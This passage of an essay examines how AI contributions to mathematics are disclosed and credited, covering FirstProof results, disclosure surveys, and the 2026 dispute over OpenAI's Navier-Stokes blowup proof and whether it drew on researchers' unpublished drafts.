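OpenAI's entry has no such record. The company ran an internal model on all ten problems (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026), and experts seem to have accepted five of its solutions. According to DeepMind's account, OpenAI admitted that people had given the model some guidance. The company did not disclose what that guidance was, so its five solutions are hard to compare with Aletheia's six.

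### What a card leaves out

A card begins when somebody types the first prompt, so it doesn't show who chose the problem or why. This hardly matters for FirstProof, where outsiders set the questions, but it matters more for the eigenweights paper, whose question came from Tony Feng's own research with two other mathematicians. Its card lists three queries, each followed by a fully correct solution. Elsewhere in the paper, Feng and colleagues explain that this success came from a wider trial on research problems, and that the AI made no progress on most of them alone. A line for "other problems tried" would make the card much more informative.

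The card also has no place for earlier literature. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in the second round of FirstProof, described in *First Proof Second Batch*. They had almost eliminated doubts about human help by running the four AI systems themselves, and they had about 30 experts grade the anonymous answers. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer passed. Several answers to one problem closely followed an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set it, down to his terminology and labels, without citing him. Abouzaid and colleagues note that they would have treated this as plagiarism in a human's work. A card for these answers would correctly show no human intervention, but it would leave out the mathematician, who deserved much of the credit.

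Having outsiders run the test solves the problem of companies reporting on themselves, and the organisers have repeated it with newer systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third round, in October 2026, the best entry passed on nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra on seven, again without interactive help. But such a test requires problems with known, unpublished solutions. When an AI solves a problem nobody had planned to test it on, readers still depend on what the people involved choose to disclose.

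DeepMind reused its card for FirstProof, but the other proposals and practices since then have taken different forms. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026, recommends that authors include a section on the tools and computing resources they used. Liu describes his own use of AI in a paragraph. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, used a language model to look for disclosures of AI use in 32,944 mathematics papers from March to August 2026. The share of papers with a disclosure rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in August. About half of the disclosing papers mentioned a substantive contribution, such as help with a proof, and the rest mentioned only uses such as editing or coding.

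This is real progress, but nobody knows how many authors didn't disclose their use of AI. Tao worries about mathematicians who use AI secretly to avoid criticism. Their readers would credit people with the AI's work and underrate the AI. Authors who want publicity have a reason to exaggerate what the AI did. A voluntary card corrects neither error if the people most likely to mislead don't fill it in.

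### Uncredited work in human papers

Someone could object that this standard is stricter for AI than for people. Human authors also leave contributions uncredited, such as a remark over coffee or a lecture that shaped their thinking. Tao points out that editors and referees work "largely without credit", and that textbooks come from generations of mathematicians restating and simplifying one another's results. Human authors also rarely publish lists of their failed attempts.

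This is quite a persuasive argument about fairness. Every number theorist learned number theory from books, so it would be odd to deny a model credit for the unit-distance disproof because it did the same. The Leiden Declaration makes a stronger case when it asks authors to look for the sources that made a result possible and to say so if they can't identify them. That request applies to papers written by humans too.

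The objection is weaker when the purpose is to judge ability. Mathematicians have a good idea of how much help a typical human author gets, and they can question the author. Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Readers have no similar experience with a new model, which may have had no human help or the help of a team of specialists. Also, in the experience of Feng and colleagues, human results very rarely turn out to be in the literature already, while AI solutions to Erdős problems repeatedly did.

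Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes subtracting from a paper everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and crediting the human authors with what remains, such as choosing the problem or creating a new concept. The interaction card omits these contributions. Guo would apply the rule to every paper, so authors would gain nothing by using AI secretly. But what remains depends on the tools available at the time, so an author could lose credit for a proof that was beyond every model in 2025 if it became routine for one in 2026.

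## The Navier-Stokes dispute of September 2026

What a model learned in training, which an interaction card doesn't record, became the subject of a bitter dispute in September 2026. Two outside researchers had been putting their drafts into an OpenAI product. Three weeks after they solved a problem closely related to one of the most famous problems in mathematics, OpenAI solved the famous one. OpenAI's proof is correct, and a computer has checked it in Lean, but where its ideas came from is disputed.

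### What OpenAI proved

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft, among other things. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed could become infinite in finite time, which mathematicians call a *blowup*. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer.

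The official problem has four versions. Versions A and B state that the flow always stays smooth, while C and D state that it can break down under a smooth external force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D.

The proof itself, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, explains why the force matters. Slightly rearranged, the equations read:

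external force = acceleration of the fluid − push from pressure − friction

Any flow of an incompressible fluid satisfies this equation if one sets the force equal to the right-hand side. But a flow whose speed becomes infinite would normally need an infinite force, and such an example would prove nothing. The difficulty is to design one in which the terms on the right cancel well enough to keep the force smooth.

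OpenAI's flow is a spinning column that gets thinner and faster. When the time left before the blowup falls by a factor of 10,000, the column's radius shrinks 100-fold and its speed rises slightly more than 100-fold. Its volume falls roughly a millionfold, so its energy, which is proportional to volume times speed squared, falls to about a hundredth. The total energy therefore stays finite, as the problem requires. On its own, the column would need an infinite force around its edge. The proof adds rings of oscillating pulses there, on ever finer scales, and their momentum cancels the infinite part of the force.

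### The year before the 88-hour run

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba, who works in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers were looking for blowups with computer models. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa instead built flows analytically from an infinite sequence of layers, each harmless on its own, that blow up when combined. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. However, the combined layers needed a force that was not smooth, so the method did not meet the Clay problem's requirements. According to Scientific American, most experts left the force out of the equations because they assumed it would make no difference.

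About a year before the dispute, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic set out to make the force smooth, with a great deal of help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blowups with a smooth force for the Euler equations and a related system | Buckmaster |
| 22 August | They verify the Euler proof in Lean | Buckmaster |
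| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets the model to work | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumours | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish the Navier-Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and talks to Buckmaster | Both |
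| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish their results, with Buckmaster's account of the talks | Public record |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes its proof | Public record |
| 11 September | 25 Fields medallists publish a declaration | Public record |

OpenAI describes the run in some detail:

1. It gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove smoothness and others tried to find a breakdown. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
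2. It also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blowup with no external force at all.
3. OpenAI then decided that Navier-Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents there from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution.
4. It had Codex collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. When a further-trained version of the model became available, it switched the agents to that.
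5. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, 130 billion of them on Navier-Stokes. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that all 300 billion would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI's executives spoke of "millions of dollars".

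Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Alpöge in a message that the model had needed "very little human input". OpenAI's account supports this if he meant mathematical input. Kambhampati's worry about prompters who know the answer doesn't apply, unless the rumours contained more than OpenAI admits. But people made several decisions that mattered, including the switch from six Millennium problems to one, so giving the same model the problem statement and waiting would not repeat the experiment.

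### What Buckmaster alleged and what OpenAI denied

The table shows Buckmaster's 7 September statement beside the replies from OpenAI and its staff. Most of the replies are in TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

| Question | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| What started the run? | OpenAI sent its first prompt only after news of his work had reached it | It was curious after hearing rumours about Anthropic, and learned later whose work lay behind them |
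| How much did people contribute? | The claim of very little human input turned out to be untrue | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics |
| Did the model have the pair's drafts? | He asked about both access and training, and got an answer only about access | Nobody saw the pair's work or looked up their data, but de-identified data from their use of its products may have improved its models |
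| Did OpenAI use the pair's method? | It took the same unusual route, through a smooth external force | The proofs differ significantly, and its Euler result has no external force |
| Did Bubeck try to remove Alpöge as an author? | Yes, twice | Never from Alpöge's own work, only from a possible rewrite of OpenAI's proof |
| Did Bubeck threaten him? | Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career by going public | Bubeck was responding to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press; he withdrew the remark and has apologised |

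Buckmaster describes his work with Alpöge as a personal collaboration that involved neither employer. Bubeck says the pair had admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Alpöge says he heard OpenAI offer a Millennium Prize if his name was removed from the paper. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they should get the prize.

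TNW notes that no independent process has tested either account of these private conversations. The last two rows of the table matter for judging how OpenAI behaved, but not for judging what its model can do. The two sides largely agree on the first row. Buckmaster said, "I am not accusing anyone of anything." When he wrote, he had not seen the proof and did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

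### The Fields medallists' declaration

Tao (2026), one of the declaration's 25 signatories, announced it on 11 September. All 25 have won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reports that the declaration describes a "severe misalignment" between the goals of AI companies and those of mathematics. Its main argument is that mathematicians solve problems to understand things, and that producing proofs ever faster could damage the conditions that produce new ideas.

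Tim Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, declined to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but points out that some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems. He counts himself among them and says the declaration might seem to imply that their temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free and early access to models but has never paid him. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford objects more strongly to proposals to reserve problems for people. He asks how cancer researchers would sound if they turned down a quick cure because they valued the experience of looking for one.

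If the medallists are right, solving a famous problem demonstrates only part of what makes a good mathematician, and people may still be needed for the rest. Buckmaster had hoped to spend weeks turning the pair's machine-written Euler proof into something readable, but he published early because of the rumours and called the result "AI slop". Lean had already confirmed that the proof was correct, but that check did not make it readable or show whose idea it was.

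### Four possible human inputs

People could have helped OpenAI's model in at least four ways that the 88-hour figure leaves out.

| Possible input | Status | What the proof would show if the model depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method | Link to the proof established; how the agents came to it is unclear | The model can finish a line of research that specialists opened |
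| News that a solution might be near | Established as the trigger; any mathematical hints are disputed | The model can solve such problems when someone has a reason to spend millions on them |
| Choice of problem | Established | The model can solve at least one of several famous problems |
| The pair's drafts in the training data | Unsupported, but not ruled out | The model can extend a nearly finished solution |

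The proof's clearest debt is to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called them the heroes of the story. Yet the version of the paper that OpenAI released on 8 September had 16 references, none of them to their work. Two days later, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) said the proof followed a strategy closely related to theirs and gave the numbers of three references to their work in the paper, so OpenAI must have added them in the meantime. Anyone who read only the first version could easily have credited the model with inventing the whole approach.

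Correcting the attribution changes who gets credit more than it changes the estimate of the model's ability. The method was already published, and a model working for any future user can read it too. Specialists had also known for years which step was missing but had not managed to carry it out. The proof is therefore strong evidence that the model can complete a difficult programme, but much weaker evidence that it could have started one.

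OpenAI admits that rumours prompted the run, but it is less clear whether they revealed anything useful. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace them, and his posts appear in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026). Every version he found went back to OpenAI employees, and he eventually heard that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier-Stokes "true". Presumably that meant that flows always stay smooth, which is the opposite of what OpenAI proved, so the rumour would have been a poor hint. However, the economist Kevin Bryan, who defended OpenAI against the charge of training on the pair's work, wrote that it had pursued a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work". If he is right, the agents may have had real guidance. In its own account, OpenAI mentions giving them only the problem's variants and, later, results from other agents.

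Even a rumour without details can matter, because a company may use it to decide where to spend its money. Willison compares this to computer security, where news that an unpatched flaw exists is now enough for someone to set agents looking for it. The proof is still the model's work, but the 88 hours are a poor guide to how soon the model would have solved the problem without the rumour.

OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems and reported solving one, but one in six is not a success rate, because OpenAI moved agents away from the other five after the Euler result. Buckmaster is suspicious about the use of a smooth force, a route he says hardly anyone else was taking. Versions C and D in the official problem description include a force, so a team that assigned all four versions would have reached the forced problem without a tip. This explains why the agents looked there, but not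 how they knew what to do next.

### Could the drafts have reached the model?

The possibility that the model was trained on the pair's work would change the estimate of its ability most, because few open problems have a nearly finished solution in a company's records. It is technically plausible. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on what people type into personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless they opt out, but excludes business accounts by default. De-identifying a draft removes the authors' names but leaves the mathematics. The newsletter also stresses that there is no evidence that the pair's work was used to train this model.

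Buckmaster noted that OpenAI had started training the model on 28 August, after he and Alpöge had their result, and took this as an admission that the training data came from that period. The inference is weak because a company can start training in August on data it collected in spring, but the date doesn't rule out his suspicion.

Comparing the proofs gives mixed evidence. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's, though Bubeck said OpenAI's Euler proof was totally different. After a first look, Alpöge thought the Navier-Stokes proof resembled another of the pair's Euler proofs more than the one they had published. That would be consistent with a leak, but also with both groups working from the same papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

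The drafts can hardly have contained everything, because the pair had not solved the official problem. They believed they had a blowup for an easier version of it. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* also proves a stronger result than the pair's on Euler, because zero counts as a smooth force. But Tao saw no reason in principle why the pair's method could not reach Navier-Stokes. If the model did start from their drafts, the remaining work may have needed more computing power than insight.

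Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports a similar complaint from another mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden. Thom had spent months discussing a problem in group theory with ChatGPT before OpenAI announced in August that its Astra model had settled a related question. The proof took the same approach as Thom's work, one that most researchers had not favoured. On 29 June he had opted out of having his chats used for training, but this did not cover earlier ones. When he asked whether his conversations had entered the training data or been available to the system, an OpenAI researcher replied in one line that they had not. Thom doesn't claim to have proof that his chats were used, but he wants OpenAI to explain the basis for its denial. So many mathematicians use ChatGPT that a few would, by coincidence, see their own private approach in an AI's proof, so two such complaints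 are weak evidence of a leak.

Juhász compares the suspected leak to someone hearing an idea, forgetting the conversation and later "rediscovering" it. This is a failure of source memory, like that of the writers who, six days later, claimed a chatbot's ideas as their own. Training normally leaves a model with no reliable record of which documents it learned something from, so asking the model would not establish whether the leak happened.

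### How to find out

Dated logs would be the easiest evidence to release. They would show when the idea of a smooth cascade first appeared in the agents' 2.7 million messages on this problem, and what that agent had just read. If it had opened a paper by Martínez-Zoroa, the source would be clear. If it had read nothing related, it could have invented the idea or the model could have picked it up in training, and the logs would not show which. The prompts would show whether anybody passed on a hint, and OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all of them.

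An audit of the training data would have to start with the facts TNW lists, namely which products and plans the pair used and whether that made their data eligible for training. If it was eligible, an independent auditor could search the data for passages from the drafts. A search for exact wording might miss paraphrases, so the auditor could also measure how much probability the model assigns to unpublished passages from the drafts, compared with similar passages that the pair never typed into Codex. The auditor would need the model version that OpenAI used in the run, because OpenAI may have trained later versions on the published papers.

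The most direct test would be to rerun the work without the suspected input. OpenAI could block the agents from reading Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, or use a version of the model whose training data ended before 15 August. Success would show that the input was unnecessary, even if the original run had used it. Failure would be harder to interpret. If the system normally succeeds half the time, one failed rerun means very little, and five in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Each rerun would cost several million dollars, so nobody is likely to run many. A cheaper test would be to ask the model only for the missing step, which is making the force smooth for one of the simpler equations.

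No such audit or rerun seems to have happened by late October, when Juhász was still writing of "alleged" failures of attribution and confidentiality. He also wrote that OpenAI had officially denied having the pair's conversations in its training data. The denial he described is firmer than the company's wording on 8 September, but outsiders cannot check it.

### Does the answer still matter?

Someone could reasonably say that later results have made the dispute irrelevant to judging AI, because even a sceptic who gives OpenAI's model no credit for Navier-Stokes has to account for them. One is Alpöge's November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026) by constructing spaces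 that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Lean has checked the main result of each.

This is a good argument for a high estimate of what AI can do in mathematics. Suppose each of the three results had a 30% chance of owing its decisive idea to private drafts. If those chances were independent, the probability that drafts explained all three would be below 3%. They are not fully independent, since a company that trains on its users' work might benefit repeatedly, but the results involve two companies and three distant fields. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 1 in a controlled test also supports a high estimate, and Astra is a weaker model than the one that solved Navier-Stokes.

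The human roles differ, however. The Riemann proof is joint work by Alpöge, a professional mathematician, and Claude, so it shows what Claude can do when working with him. Judging how much Claude could do with a less expert partner, or alone, would require a record of what Alpöge contributed. The Poincaré disproof is closer to the Navier-Stokes case, because the credit goes to a company's internal model. People at OpenAI must at least have decided to work on the problem and to publish the result.

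The dispute therefore has more bearing on which very hard problems AI will solve next than on whether it can solve them. If the Navier-Stokes proof depended mainly on a published method and a large budget, AI should first solve problems for which specialists have already worked out most of an approach. If the proof also depended on unpublished drafts, AI would be able to solve fewer problems than the proof suggests, and mathematicians would have good reason to keep their best ideas out of chatbots.
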